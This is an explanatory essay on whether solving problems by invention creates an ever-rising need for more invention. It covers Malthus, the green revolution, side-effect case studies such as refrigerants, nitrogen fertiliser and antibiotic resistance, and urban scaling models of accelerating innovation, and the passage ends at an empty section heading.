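# The technological treadmill: does solving problems by invention create an ever-rising need for more invention?

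## What does the treadmill critique claim?

People who make the treadmill critique accept that inventions solve problems, but argue that the solutions bring new problems. A society that relies on invention therefore has to invent faster and faster or lose what it has gained. They compare it to a runner on a belt that keeps speeding up.

The science writer Thomas Hornigold made the whole argument in a short 2017 essay. Hornigold argues that the way industrial societies deal with food, fossil fuels, the climate and compound interest assumes that technology will keep improving. Farmers have to feed more people from much the same land. Engineers have to replace dwindling fossil fuels before the emissions do too much damage. Lenders who charge compound interest count on borrowers becoming richer. Yet the technical growth this requires also creates new dangers. Hornigold extends the argument to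 AI with the line "we're all accelerationists now" (an accelerationist is someone who wants technological change to go faster).

### The famine that did not come

The critique is a reply to a forecast that failed. In 1798 the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. "Population, when unchecked, increases in a geometrical ratio," he wrote in its central passage, reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook. This means that population multiplies by the same factor in every period. He thought food grows only arithmetically, by the same amount in every period. Malthus assumed that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years. If population and food both start at 1, and food grows by 1 every twenty-five years, then after 225 years population reaches 512 and food reaches 10. On this reasoning, the shortage of food would cause misery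 of one kind or another, which would limit the population long before then.

The world's population has grown from about a billion when Malthus wrote to 8.2 billion in 2024. According to *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), produced by the World Food Programme and four other UN agencies, about 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of humanity, still faced hunger in 2025. But that share has been falling, and contrary to what Malthus expected, a shortage of food does not limit how many people can live.

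One of Malthus's two errors was his claim that harvests could grow only arithmetically. In his 1970 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug reported that the average Mexican wheat yield had risen from 750 kilograms per hectare to just under 3,000 in twenty-six years. The yield had doubled about every thirteen years, roughly twice as fast as Malthus expected an unchecked population to.

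Malthus's other mistake was to infer that the birth rate would stay the same because he saw no sign that the "passion between the sexes" was fading. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to UN figures cited by IISD (the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation). The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from the UN's estimate of around 30 per cent a decade earlier.

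Hornigold leaves out the fall in births, an important omission. If better harvests alone had averted famine, yields would have to keep rising for as long as the population grew. The UN projects that the population will rise by about a quarter from its 2024 level and then stop growing. Demand for crops may well grow by more than that, because richer people eat more meat, which takes more grain to produce, but this is still a very different prospect from 512 to 10.

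### One solution calling for the next

Proponents of the treadmill critique focus on harvests. They take a phrase from Borlaug himself, who thought the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice across Asia in the 1960s, had won only a "breathing space". If fully implemented, he thought, it could feed people for three decades, but that success would then be lost unless population growth slowed.

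His lecture also describes how one fix created the need for another. In Mexico, fertiliser raised yields to four and a half tonnes per hectare, but then the plants began to fall over under their own weight, which farmers call lodging. From 1954, breeders crossed the Mexican wheats with Norin 10, a very short Japanese wheat. The resulting dwarf wheats could yield nine tonnes in ideal conditions. India and Pakistan then adopted them, but the wheats did well there only with a lot of fertiliser. India's nitrogen use rose from 58,000 tonnes in 1950–51 to 1.2 million in 1969–70, even though the new varieties produced at least twice as much extra grain per kilo of nitrogen as the old ones.

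The sowing date hardly mattered while poor soil limited every crop, but it then became important. With the new seed and enough fertiliser, a farmer who planted wheat and rice on time could harvest twelve tonnes of grain per hectare a year, while one who planted late got seven. As a result, farmers wanted tractors and waited a year or two to get one. Bullocks could no longer thresh the bigger harvest before the monsoon, so village workshops built hundreds of thousands of small threshing machines. Indian farmers sank some 70,000 private wells in a single season.

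Invention is making a new technique, as the wheat breeders did when they crossed Norin 10 into Mexican wheat. Innovation is putting a technique to wide use, and it can fail even when the invention is good. The rice variety IR 8 brought phenomenal gains in West Pakistan but only modest ones in the monsoon areas of India, where the climate did not suit it. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The research programme that the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation set up in 1943 to help Mexico had a beneficial externality, because Indian villagers also gained from it. A heavily fertilised field has a harmful one for people who draw their drinking water downstream. Many of the new problems that the treadmill critique points to are harmful externalities. They come as a surprise partly because the people who choose a technique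 are often not the people it harms.

### The argument set out as premises

Hornigold's essay is brief and runs its steps together. Separated, they look like this:

1. Solutions create new problems. Wide use of an invention has side effects, and some of these need solving in their turn.
2. The required pace of invention rises. A rate of invention that was enough for one generation is too slow for the next.
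3. Each invention costs more effort than the last.
4. Society cannot stop, because people and debts depend on continued growth.

The conclusion is that society must accelerate or fall back.

These steps depend on one another less than the image of the treadmill suggests. Inventions can have side effects without the required pace of invention rising, since new problems might keep appearing at a steady rate. The rising pace needs its own argument, and the best-known one comes from the physicist Geoffrey West, who derives ever-shorter cycles of innovation from the way cities grow. The claim that invention is getting harder is also separate, because it concerns how many researchers a given pace requires, not what pace a society needs. If it were false, a society could still need to invent ever faster, but it would need fewer researchers to do so.

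The critique depends most on the claim that society cannot stop. Without it, the critique is only that people who want more growth will need more invention, which hardly anyone disputes. The claim also combines two quite different kinds of dependence. Billions of people eat grain that farmers could not grow without modern fertiliser and seed, and legislation cannot remove that dependence. Debt may also create a need for growth, but debts are contracts that governments and courts can rewrite, and economists disagree about whether interest obliges an economy to grow at all.

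"Fall back" is also ambiguous. A society that stopped inventing would keep every technique it already had, so it would seem to stand still. It would fall back only if those techniques began to fail, for example because a fungus evolved past a crop's resistance, a mine ran out, or waste from an old process built up. So the conclusion needs an account of how past solutions decay, and how quickly.

### Three strengths of the claim

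Much of the disagreement about the treadmill arises because people use the word for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that inventions have side effects. A stronger one, the upkeep claim, is that a society always needs a constant stream of new inventions to keep what it has. The strongest, the runaway claim, is that the stream it needs grows without limit. Only the runaway claim leads to Hornigold's conclusion.

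Borlaug's wheat supplies an example of each of the weaker claims. The threshing problem was a side effect of the larger harvest, which was too much for the bullocks. Small threshing machines solved it, and nobody had to invent a better thresher every year to get the grain in. Plant disease requires upkeep. After southern leaf blight swept through maize in the United States in the summer of 1970, Borlaug concluded that the only protection was a "constant flow" of new resistant varieties to keep ahead of changes in the pathogens. Breeders must keep working to maintain yields, but the work need not grow. If a fungus takes, say, ten years to overcome a resistant variety, breeders need a new variety every ten years, and the same number of breeders can keep supplying them as long as each new source of resistance is no harder to find than the last.

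The runaway claim holds only if the need itself keeps growing. In Borlaug's lecture, the only thing that grows this way is population. It was growing by two per cent a year in 1970, and he expected it to reach 6.5 billion by 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, and the UN now projects a peak. Other needs, such as energy use and income per head, may keep growing even where population does not, but showing that takes separate evidence.

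The claim that invention creates a runaway need for more invention requires evidence that the new problems, taken together, keep getting bigger or arriving sooner relative to society's ability to deal with them. A list of inventions that caused new problems, however long, cannot show this, because it leaves out how large each new problem was compared with the old one and how soon it arrived. The same list is compatible with a need for invention that shrinks over time, stays level or explodes.

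Some critics told Borlaug that the green revolution had created more problems than it solved. He answered that it was far better for people to struggle "with new problems caused by abundance" than with famine. This is a good answer to anyone who only counts problems, because it considers how serious they are. But he did not measure anything, and by his own account the gain was temporary. His answer also does not refute the upkeep claim, that a society needs a steady supply of inventions merely to stay as it is. Such a society will suffer if a war or a long neglect of research interrupts the supply, even if the supply never has to grow.

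### Other treadmills and traps

Three older ideas share the critique's vocabulary, but each has a different mechanism, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described the agricultural treadmill in 1958. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of farm research (AKST stands for agricultural knowledge, science and technology), explains how it works. The first farmers to adopt a cheaper or more productive technique make a windfall because prices have not yet changed. As others follow, total output rises and the price falls. Farmers who have not adopted the technique now earn less for the same work, so they must adopt it or leave farming, and those who remain take over the land of those who leave. No single farm is big enough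 to hold the price up, so none can keep the gain for long. Economists still use the idea. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) combines it with Martin Luther King's criticism of farm policy to examine how racial discrimination was connected to the changes in American farming between 1920 and 1969, when Black farmers fell from 14 to 4 per cent of all farm operators. Cochrane's treadmill does not depend on inventions having harmful side effects. The pressure falls on individual producers, while the public gets cheaper food and workers move into other jobs.

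Allan Schnaiberg, an American sociologist, introduced the treadmill of production in 1980 to explain why environmental damage in the United States had grown so much since the Second World War. In his theory, according to Leguizamón's *Treadmill of production*, firms compete for profit by investing in machinery that uses more energy and less labour, and by expanding output. More output means more "withdrawals" of natural resources and more "additions" of pollution. Workers want jobs and governments want votes and tax revenue, so both side with investors in favour of growth. Schnaiberg thought cleaner technology would not end the process, because firms would expand production until they had offset the saving on each unit. Firms in his theory use invention to expand for profit, whereas in the treadmill critique they invent to repair the damage that earlier inventions did. He therefore favoured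 political remedies, including taxes on energy and materials and incentives to employ more people.

The idea closest to Hornigold's is the progress trap, which the Canadian writer Ronald Wright popularized in a 2004 lecture series. Wright (2019), in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, defines it as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". Stone Age hunters became so skilled that they killed game faster than it could breed, and most of the survivors turned to farming. Irrigation eventually left the Sumerians' fields, in what is now Iraq, too salty to farm. A review in Quill and Quire, a Canadian book magazine, cites Wright's example of hunters who made progress by learning to kill two mammoths instead of one, then learned to kill 200 by driving them over a cliff.

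Wright's cases support the claim that solutions can create worse problems, but they don't show a need for ever-faster invention. The problem in each case is scale, and a society that invents slowly can fall into the same trap. People also often escaped without a new technique, by moving from exhausted land to land that others had not yet used up. Wright thinks this is no longer possible because civilisation covers the world. He puts his hope in a choice to slow down, through restraint and sharing the wealth that people have already taken from nature. The fourth premise of the treadmill critique implies that people cannot make that choice.

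## Does each solution create more problems than it removes?

People disagree about whether the side effects of inventions, added together, outweigh the problems the inventions removed. The American geographer Jared Diamond thought they did. In a passage from *Collapse* (2005), quoted in Resilience's *The revolution will not be blogged, either*, he wrote that the technical advances of the twentieth century were "creating difficult new problems faster than they have been solving old problems". If he was right, each round of fixes leaves more to fix than the one before, but if the new problems are usually smaller than the old ones, the need for further fixes eventually dies out.

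### Why solutions cause problems

Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, coined the term "revenge effects" for unforeseen consequences that create new problems or undo old solutions. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gremlin in the Machine*, Tenner thinks nearly every technical development has them.

Solutions create new problems partly because designers work from a simplified picture of the world. The archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw argues in *The Importance of a Long-Term Perspective* that people perceive only part of their environment, so their actions affect many things they never considered. When Henry Ford began to mass-produce cheap cars, he did not foresee a billion of them, or cities such as Phoenix and Las Vegas that cannot function without them. Even careful designers cannot foresee everything. Santa Clara University's *The unanticipated consequences of technology*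 summarises the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's point that a real system has too many connected parts to model in full and changes while people study it. Some inventions also work before anyone knows why, which makes surprises likely, though Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* adds that not all the surprises are bad.

Other harms appear only when a product is widely used. One leaking fridge has no measurable effect on the atmosphere, but a hundred million may have a large one. *Toward a ‘Good’ Anthropocene* (Grunwald, 2026) describes a latency period between a product's success and the discovery of its harm. This period lasted decades for asbestos, the ozone hole and climate change, and a few years for social media. A trial with a thousand users cannot reveal such a harm, and by the time anyone sees it, a whole industry depends on the product.

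Unlike engine knock, bacteria can adapt to the chemicals used against them. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria, and any that withstand it multiply. Bergkessel, Forte and Gilbert explain in *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* (2023) that half-treated infections are especially dangerous because they leave large populations of bacteria in which resistance can evolve. Bacteria in hospitals can then pass resistance genes to one another, even between species.

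People also come to depend on a solution. Surgeons and cancer doctors now give treatments that many patients would not survive without antibiotics to prevent infection. This dependence may do no harm in itself, but it makes a harmful technique hard to give up, so people need a replacement before they can ban it.

### The case that harm is the norm

The fullest statement of the critique is *Development in Progress*, a long essay by The Consilience Project, which publishes work on threats to civilisation. The essay calls the usual idea of progress immature because it counts the benefits that inventors intended and ignores most of the side effects. Its first example is Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors who found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Lead damages the brain, especially in children. American cars released more than 90,000 tonnes of it in 1979, and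 the last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. The essay cites an estimate that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. Petrol accounts for only part of that figure, which also covers sources such as paint, pipes and batteries, but leaded petrol still did far more harm than the engine knock it prevented.

The essay then discusses asbestos, the pesticide DDT, the painkiller Vioxx and thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that killed or deformed thousands of babies. It argues that harm is normal and that these cases are merely easy to see. It adds that manufacturers often knew of the harm and hid it, which is a reason to want stricter rules more than new inventions.

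A list of disasters cannot show that inventions usually do harm, because the writers chose the cases for being disasters. To test the claim, someone would have to pick inventions at random, perhaps from old patents, and find out how each turned out. The writers accept that nobody wants smallpox back or surgery without anaesthetic, and they expect any good future to include advanced technology. They want inventors to look for side effects beforehand and either design them out or pay for them.

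They also say that harms grow in step with the economy. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because harm that grows at the same rate as output always takes the same share of it. But growing harm becomes dangerous where it builds up in something that does not grow, such as the atmosphere.

Grunwald argues that societies spend a growing share of their money and talent on repair as the side effects of technology accumulate. In his account, a successful product spreads, its side effects build up, and engineers develop a second technology to deal with them. The second technology often works, at least in part, but then it spreads too and has side effects of its own. Air conditioning protects people from a hotter climate, yet it uses about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, most of which still comes from fossil fuels. Electric cars cut emissions but need metals whose mining harms people and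 land in Congo. In the extreme case, which he offers only as a thought experiment, repairs would use up all of a society's money and talent, and progress would stop.

Grunwald gives no figures for the share over time. His main example of current spending is the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that go into IT security and AI data centres, but companies build data centres mostly to sell new services. Official accounts cover one kind of repair, environmental protection. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts spending on it at about 2 per cent of the EU's GDP, a share that has changed little since 2006. This leaves out cybersecurity and most of the cost of replacing fossil fuels, so Grunwald could still be right about the total, but the part that statisticians have measured has not risen as he describes.

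### The follow-on ratio

The disagreement is clearer if we define a follow-on ratio, k, as the size of the new problems that people create for each unit of problem they solve. This ratio is a deliberate simplification, not an established measure. Suppose that people solve a problem that kills 100 people a year, and the solution creates three new problems that each kill 10 people a year. There are now three problems instead of one, but k is only 0.3.

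Suppose a society starts with 100 units of problem, solves them all, then solves all the problems those solutions caused, and so on. The first round of follow-on problems is 100 × k units, the second is 100 × k², and the tenth is 100 × k¹⁰. If k is below 1, the total, including the original 100, is 100 ÷ (1 − k) units.

| k | Size of the tenth round | Total if the chain never stops |
|---|---|---|
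| 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 259 | no limit |

At k = 0.9, the society ends up doing ten times the work it seemed to have at the start. That would feel like a treadmill to the people doing it, but the work does run out. At k = 1, the load stays the same in every round forever, which is the upkeep claim. The runaway claim needs k to be above 1, and Diamond's remark implies that it is.

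The time between rounds also matters. If rounds come fifty years apart, k = 1.1 means that the burden grows by only about 0.2 per cent a year. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after fifty years, so it could cope with any k up to 2.7 without spending a larger share of its income on repairs. If rounds come ten years apart, the limit falls to 1.2. Shorter gaps therefore make the burden harder to bear, even if each new harm is no bigger than before. Coping in this way also requires growth to continue.

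### Refrigerants

Domestic refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks poisoned people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could replace these chemicals. CFCs were neither flammable nor toxic in ordinary use, and manufacturers put them into fridges, air conditioners, aerosols and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

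In this step the new problem was far larger than the old one of leaking fridges. A NASA simulation published in 2009 suggested that, without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

Later refrigerants, by contrast, have so far created smaller problems than they removed. Manufacturers moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so spare the ozone layer, but which trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of the common HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,300 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with about 10,200 times for CFC-12, which it replaced. In 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. One newer substitute, HFO-1234yf, warms the planet less than carbon dioxide does, kilogram for kilogram. It breaks down within weeks into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain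 carries into rivers and groundwater, where it lasts almost indefinitely. German authorities have proposed classing the acid as harmful to reproduction, though the amounts in water are mostly far below those that harm laboratory animals. The acid is building up, but on present evidence it is a much smaller problem than the warming from HFCs.

So the ratio was once enormous and has since been well below 1. The ozone layer is recovering, and the scientists who advise the treaty's members expect it to return to its 1980 level over Antarctica around 2066. Refrigerators have also caused problems that ended. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* recounts that children playing hide-and-seek suffocated in abandoned fridges whose doors latched from the outside, and that engineers replaced the latches with doors that push open. The change took a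 public outcry, but the new doors needed no further fix.

### Nitrogen fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it straight from the air. Fritz Haber turned it into ammonia in 1909, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work on an industrial scale. The Consilience Project, which criticizes the usual story of progress, reports that almost two-fifths of the people now alive (more than three billion) would not exist without the Haber-Bosch process.

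Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers spread. Some of the rest washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen in the water, and hundreds of coastal areas now have "dead zones" where fish cannot live. Soil bacteria turn another part into nitrous oxide, which warms the planet about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide and stays in the air for more than a century. Its concentration has risen from about 270 parts per billion before industrialisation to 338 in 2024, mostly because of farming. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, and now that CFC production has nearly ended, it does more damage to the ozone layer than anything else people emit. Nitrogen fertiliser can also make soil acidic, which farmers correct with lime.

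The Consilience Project adds a long list of harms to health, from heavy metals in the soil to obesity. It admits that the causal links vary. Blaming fertiliser for obesity, for instance, means treating plentiful food as the problem. Borlaug's answer, that abundance is a better problem than famine, still seems right.

Measured in lives, the later problems are much smaller than the one fertiliser removed. But the balance depends on how much fertiliser a farmer already uses, because each extra bag adds less food, until more fertiliser mostly adds pollution. The *European Nitrogen Assessment* (2011) put the damage from nitrogen pollution in the EU at between 70 and 320 billion euros a year, more than double the extra income that nitrogen fertiliser brought to Europe's farmers. The damage includes nitrogen from exhausts and power stations, so the comparison overstates the harm from farming. It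 still suggests that European farmers were using more fertiliser than was worthwhile, even though Europe could not have done without it altogether. Farmers can cut the excess mostly by spreading less, at better times, which hardly requires inventions to come ever faster.

### Antibiotics and resistance

In 1901 infections caused about a third of all deaths in the United States and Britain. By 1990 they caused about 5 per cent, as Bergkessel and colleagues show. Clean water and better living conditions caused much of this decline. American deaths from infection were already falling by 2.8 per cent a year between 1900 and 1938. Doctors then got sulfa drugs and, from 1942, penicillin, and between 1938 and 1952 deaths from infection fell by 8.2 per cent a year. At the earlier rate, deaths in 1952 would have been 67 per cent of the 1938 level, but they were about 30 per cent. *Modern Medicine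 and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* finds that sulfa drugs alone cut American deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32 per cent between 1937 and 1943.

Resistance is the follow-on problem, and researchers have measured it unusually well. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated that 4.71 million people died in 2021 with drug-resistant infections, and that 1.14 million of them would have lived if the same infections had been treatable. Only the smaller figure belongs in k, because antibiotics caused the resistance but not the infections.

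The harm from antibiotic resistance is small compared with the benefit of antibiotics. *The future of antibiotics* conservatively estimates that antibiotics save about one in four patients who catch pneumonia outside hospital. At that rate, treating 4.6 million such patients saves as many people as resistance killed in 2021. Hospitals alone treat several times that many people for pneumonia each year, and pneumonia is only one of the infections that antibiotics cure.

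Drug resistance may kill more people than models suggest. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a study of nearly 10,000 patients in 41 Asian hospitals. Resistance accounted for 19.8 per cent of deaths from severe infections caught in those hospitals, against 10.5 per cent in earlier modelling. Even if the global toll were also double the modelled figure, k would remain well below 1. The researchers found little or no difference in mortality between resistant and treatable infections in the region's high-income hospitals, so good care can offset much of the harm.

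The harm from antibiotic resistance also has a limit. If every antibiotic failed, people would be roughly back where they were before 1937, perhaps somewhat worse off because many more old and frail people now need operations and chemotherapy. Resistance mostly cancels the drugs' benefits, so it is hard to see how k could go far above 1.

Resistance is nevertheless getting worse. One in six laboratory-confirmed infections worldwide was resistant in 2023, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), published by PAHO, the World Health Organization's office for the Americas. Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths from resistance in 2050, about 70 per cent more than in 2022. This is a rise of 1.9 per cent a year, slower than the world economy has usually grown. Much of the rise reflects an ageing population. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths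 from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80 per cent among people over 70.

Drug makers are not keeping up with resistance. A new antibiotic costs about $1.5 billion to develop, doctors hold it in reserve, and patients take it for days instead of years, so several small firms that won approval for one went bankrupt. In the forecasts by Naghavi and colleagues, better care and wider access to antibiotics would avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against the hardest group of bacteria to treat would avert 11.1 million deaths from resistance. Most of the gain would come from innovation that needs little invention. Using fewer antibiotics helps only modestly. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* links a 10 per cent cut in use to about 38,000 fewer deaths a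 year, some 3 per cent of the toll. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, reports that 183 countries have a plan against resistance but only 42 have funded theirs.

### The long-run record

For the problems that kill people, deaths have fallen over the past two centuries, when they should have risen if k had been above 1. Around 1800 roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and in 2023 fewer than four in a hundred did. By the researcher Alex de Waal's count, great famines killed nearly a million people a year between 1870 and 1970 and have killed less than a tenth as many a year since 1980, although war has recently caused famine again in Sudan and Gaza. Storms, floods, droughts and earthquakes killed about half a million people a year in the 1920s. They now kill tens of thousands in a typical year, although the population is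 four times as large.

The Consilience Project disputes records of this kind. It points out, correctly, that much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer infant deaths, but that is hardly an objection. It also says that poverty has barely fallen in thirty years if the line is $6.85 a day. That is true of the number of poor people, about 3.5 billion, but the world's population has grown by half since 1990, so the share below the line has dropped from about two-thirds to under half. Its better argument is that battle deaths are a poor measure of safety when stored weapons could kill far more people than any past war did.

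In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch replies to this critique by arguing that problems are inevitable but soluble. He holds that people can do anything the laws of physics allow if they have the knowledge, and that there is no limit to the knowledge they can gain. On this view, we should expect each solution to bring new problems, and their arrival is not a sign of failure. Deutsch thinks it would be dangerous to stop, because asteroids and plagues will come anyway, and a society that has stopped learning will not know what to do about them.

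Deutsch can accept any value of k, as long as knowledge grows faster than problems do. But he does not promise that people will always solve a soluble problem in time. Avoiding disaster can depend on luck, as it did with the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen observed in his 1995 Nobel lecture in chemistry that industry might have used bromine in place of chlorine. Because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone understood why, even though the problem would have been just as soluble in principle.

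Some harms also remain after people find a solution. A species that dies out is gone, whatever people learn later. Grunwald gives the example of a network of machines that take carbon dioxide from the air and bury it. Later generations might have to keep it running for centuries, through wars and economic crises, or let the warming return.

Averages are worst at showing harms that could kill everyone. If, for illustration, nuclear weapons had a 1 per cent chance per century of doing so, the expected loss among today's 8.2 billion people would be 82 million lives a century, or 820,000 a year, not far below the toll of drug resistance. Yet mortality statistics would show no deaths from this risk until the catastrophe happened. The long-run record is therefore strong evidence about harms that are frequent and quick to appear, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A society could have a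 k of 0.3 on every problem it has measured and still be heading for a catastrophe that destroys it.

### Why nobody has measured k

Measuring k for a whole society would mean adding up very different kinds of harm, such as early deaths, lost IQ points, extinct species and the risk of war. Health researchers have a partial answer in the disability-adjusted life-year, which counts the years people lose to early death or spend in poor health. But the choice of unit changes the result. Naghavi and colleagues expect deaths from antibiotic resistance to rise by 70 per cent between 2022 and 2050, but lost life-years by only 9 per cent, because most of the extra deaths will be among old people.

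The size of the solved problem is just as uncertain, since it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If all CFCs did was stop fridges from poisoning people, they look far more harmful than useful. They look better if cheap, safe refrigeration would otherwise have come decades later, because then they also prevented a great deal of food from spoiling. Fertiliser is even harder to assess. It allowed billions more people to live, and those people drive cars, heat homes and catch diseases. If all their problems count as side effects of fertiliser, its k is huge, but then their lives should count as a benefit too.

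Causes also overlap. Steam engines, cars, cement and cattle all contribute to climate change, and no formula divides it fairly among them. Recent inventions also tend to look better than they are, because the harm from something that came into wide use ten years ago may not have appeared yet. An honest estimate made in 1970, forty years after CFCs went on sale, would have put their k close to zero.

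## Must innovation keep speeding up to sustain growth?

Even if its solutions did no harm, a society might have to invent faster and faster, because a growing population could use up each new supply of food or energy sooner than the last. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) makes the best-known mathematical argument for this. Geoffrey West, one of its five authors, took the argument to a wider public. According to Scientific American's *Why Innovation Won't Defuse the Population Bomb*, he told a conference in 2011 that society would eventually need "an Information Technology revolution or an industrial revolution every year".

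### The growth equation

The argument starts from a regularity in data on cities. If you plot the total wages of each city in a country against its population, the points lie close to a curve of this form:

Y = Y₀ × N^β

N is the population, Y is the total, and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β (beta) sets how the total changes with population. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice the total; if β is above 1, it has more than twice the total, and the scaling is superlinear. At β = 1.15, for example, doubling the population multiplies the total by 2.22, so the total per person rises by 11 per cent.

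Bettencourt and colleagues then treat Y as the resources that a city obtains each year. Supporting one person costs R a year, and adding one person, for instance by raising a child, costs E once. If the city spends all its resources on these two things, then Y = R × N + E × dN/dt, where dN/dt is the number of people it adds per year. Substituting the scaling law for Y and rearranging gives the growth equation:

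dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

What happens next depends on β, because resources per person are Y₀ × N^(β−1).

If β is below 1, resources per person fall as the city grows, until they only just cover upkeep and growth stops. With β = 0.8 and Y₀ ten times R, the city stops growing at 100,000 people. Animals grow in much the same way, because a large body uses less energy per kilogram than a small one.

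If β is exactly 1, resources per person are the same at every city size, and the city grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. Growth continues indefinitely, but the city's size remains finite at any given time.

If β is above 1, a larger city has more left over per person after upkeep, so its percentage growth rate rises as it grows. Each doubling takes less time than the one before. At β = 1.1, and ignoring upkeep, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes ten years, the second takes 9.3 and the third 8.7, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 149 years. At that moment the equation gives an infinite population, which is a finite-time singularity. (The city must start above a minimum size. Below it, resources do not cover upkeep and the city shrinks.)

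No city can reach the singularity, because resources run short first. In the model, the city can then no longer maintain itself and collapses.

### Why the deadlines get closer

Solving the growth equation for β above 1 gives the time until the blow-up, starting from a population of N:

t = −E ÷ ((β − 1) × R) × ln(1 − (R/Y₀) × N^(1−β))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a large city this is close to a simpler expression:

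t ≈ E ÷ ((β − 1) × Y₀ × N^(β−1))

Population is in the denominator, so a larger city has less time before its blow-up date. To avoid collapse, people have to change the terms of the equation, for example by finding a new source of energy. Bettencourt and colleagues call this a reset, because the city starts along a new curve with a new blow-up date. But the city starts each new cycle with a larger population, so people have less time to innovate again than they had before. The paper calls this an "accelerating treadmill".

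The treadmill accelerates slowly, however. At β = 1.1, doubling the population shortens the deadline by only 7 per cent, and halving the deadline takes about a thousandfold increase in population. At β = 1.2, halving it takes a 32-fold increase.

The shortening also depends on how much each innovation changes E, Y₀ and β. An innovation that changed none of them would postpone nothing, because the city would stay on the same curve towards the same blow-up date. An invention that makes people more productive raises Y₀ and so brings the next blow-up nearer, while anything that increases the resources needed to add a person, such as longer schooling, raises E and delays it. The intervals shrink only if these changes are too small to offset the larger population. At β = 1.1, a rise of about 7 per cent in E/Y₀ for every doubling of the population would cancel the shortening completely.

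Bettencourt and colleagues assume that the ratio of E to R stays near 20 years, because a person takes about that long to become productive. The assumption is reasonable, but for a large city the ratio of E to Y₀ matters instead, and innovations are supposed to change that ratio.

### The evidence from cities

The scaling law itself has a good deal of support. Bettencourt and colleagues collected data on hundreds of cities in the United States, China and Europe, and found that the exponents fell into groups.

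| Quantity | Where | β | Per person, in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | United States, 2001 | 1.27 | 21% more |
| New AIDS cases | United States, 2002–03 | 1.23 | 17% more |
| Serious crimes | United States, 2003 | 1.16 | 12% more |
| GDP | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 11% more |
| Total wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Housing | United States, 1990 | 1.00 | the same |
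| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations | United States, 2001 | 0.77 | 15% less |

People in larger cities earn more and patent more, but they also suffer more crime and disease. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute all of this to social contact, which is more frequent where more people live close together. People also walk faster in larger cities. Larger cities need less infrastructure per person, however, because one road can serve many people.

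Some of the estimates are imprecise. For GDP in European cities, β is 1.26, with a plausible range of 1.09 to 1.46. Other researchers have found similar patterns, though. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* examined Sweden's 75 labour market areas in 2012 and found exponents of 1.20 for company turnover and 1.13 for property tax.

The evidence for ever-shorter cycles is much thinner because it comes mainly from one city. Bettencourt and colleagues plotted New York's population growth rate over time and found bursts of accelerating growth separated by brief slowdowns, with each burst shorter than the last. The blow-up time they estimated for each burst fell as the population rose, as the equation predicts with β = 1.09.

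The match is striking, but a single city offers only a handful of bursts. New York also grew largely by migration, and the United States sharply restricted immigration in the 1920s, so politics may explain a slowdown as well as resources do. The pattern has not clearly continued either. With β = 1.09, the paper's formula gives a city of 7.9 million, New York's population in 1950, about 53 years until the blow-up. The city lost a tenth of its people in the 1970s, recovered, and had 8.8 million in 2020. That rise of about 11 per cent in seventy years is not runaway growth, though a defender could call the 1970s a crisis and the recovery a reset.

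### Fifty years for a city of a million

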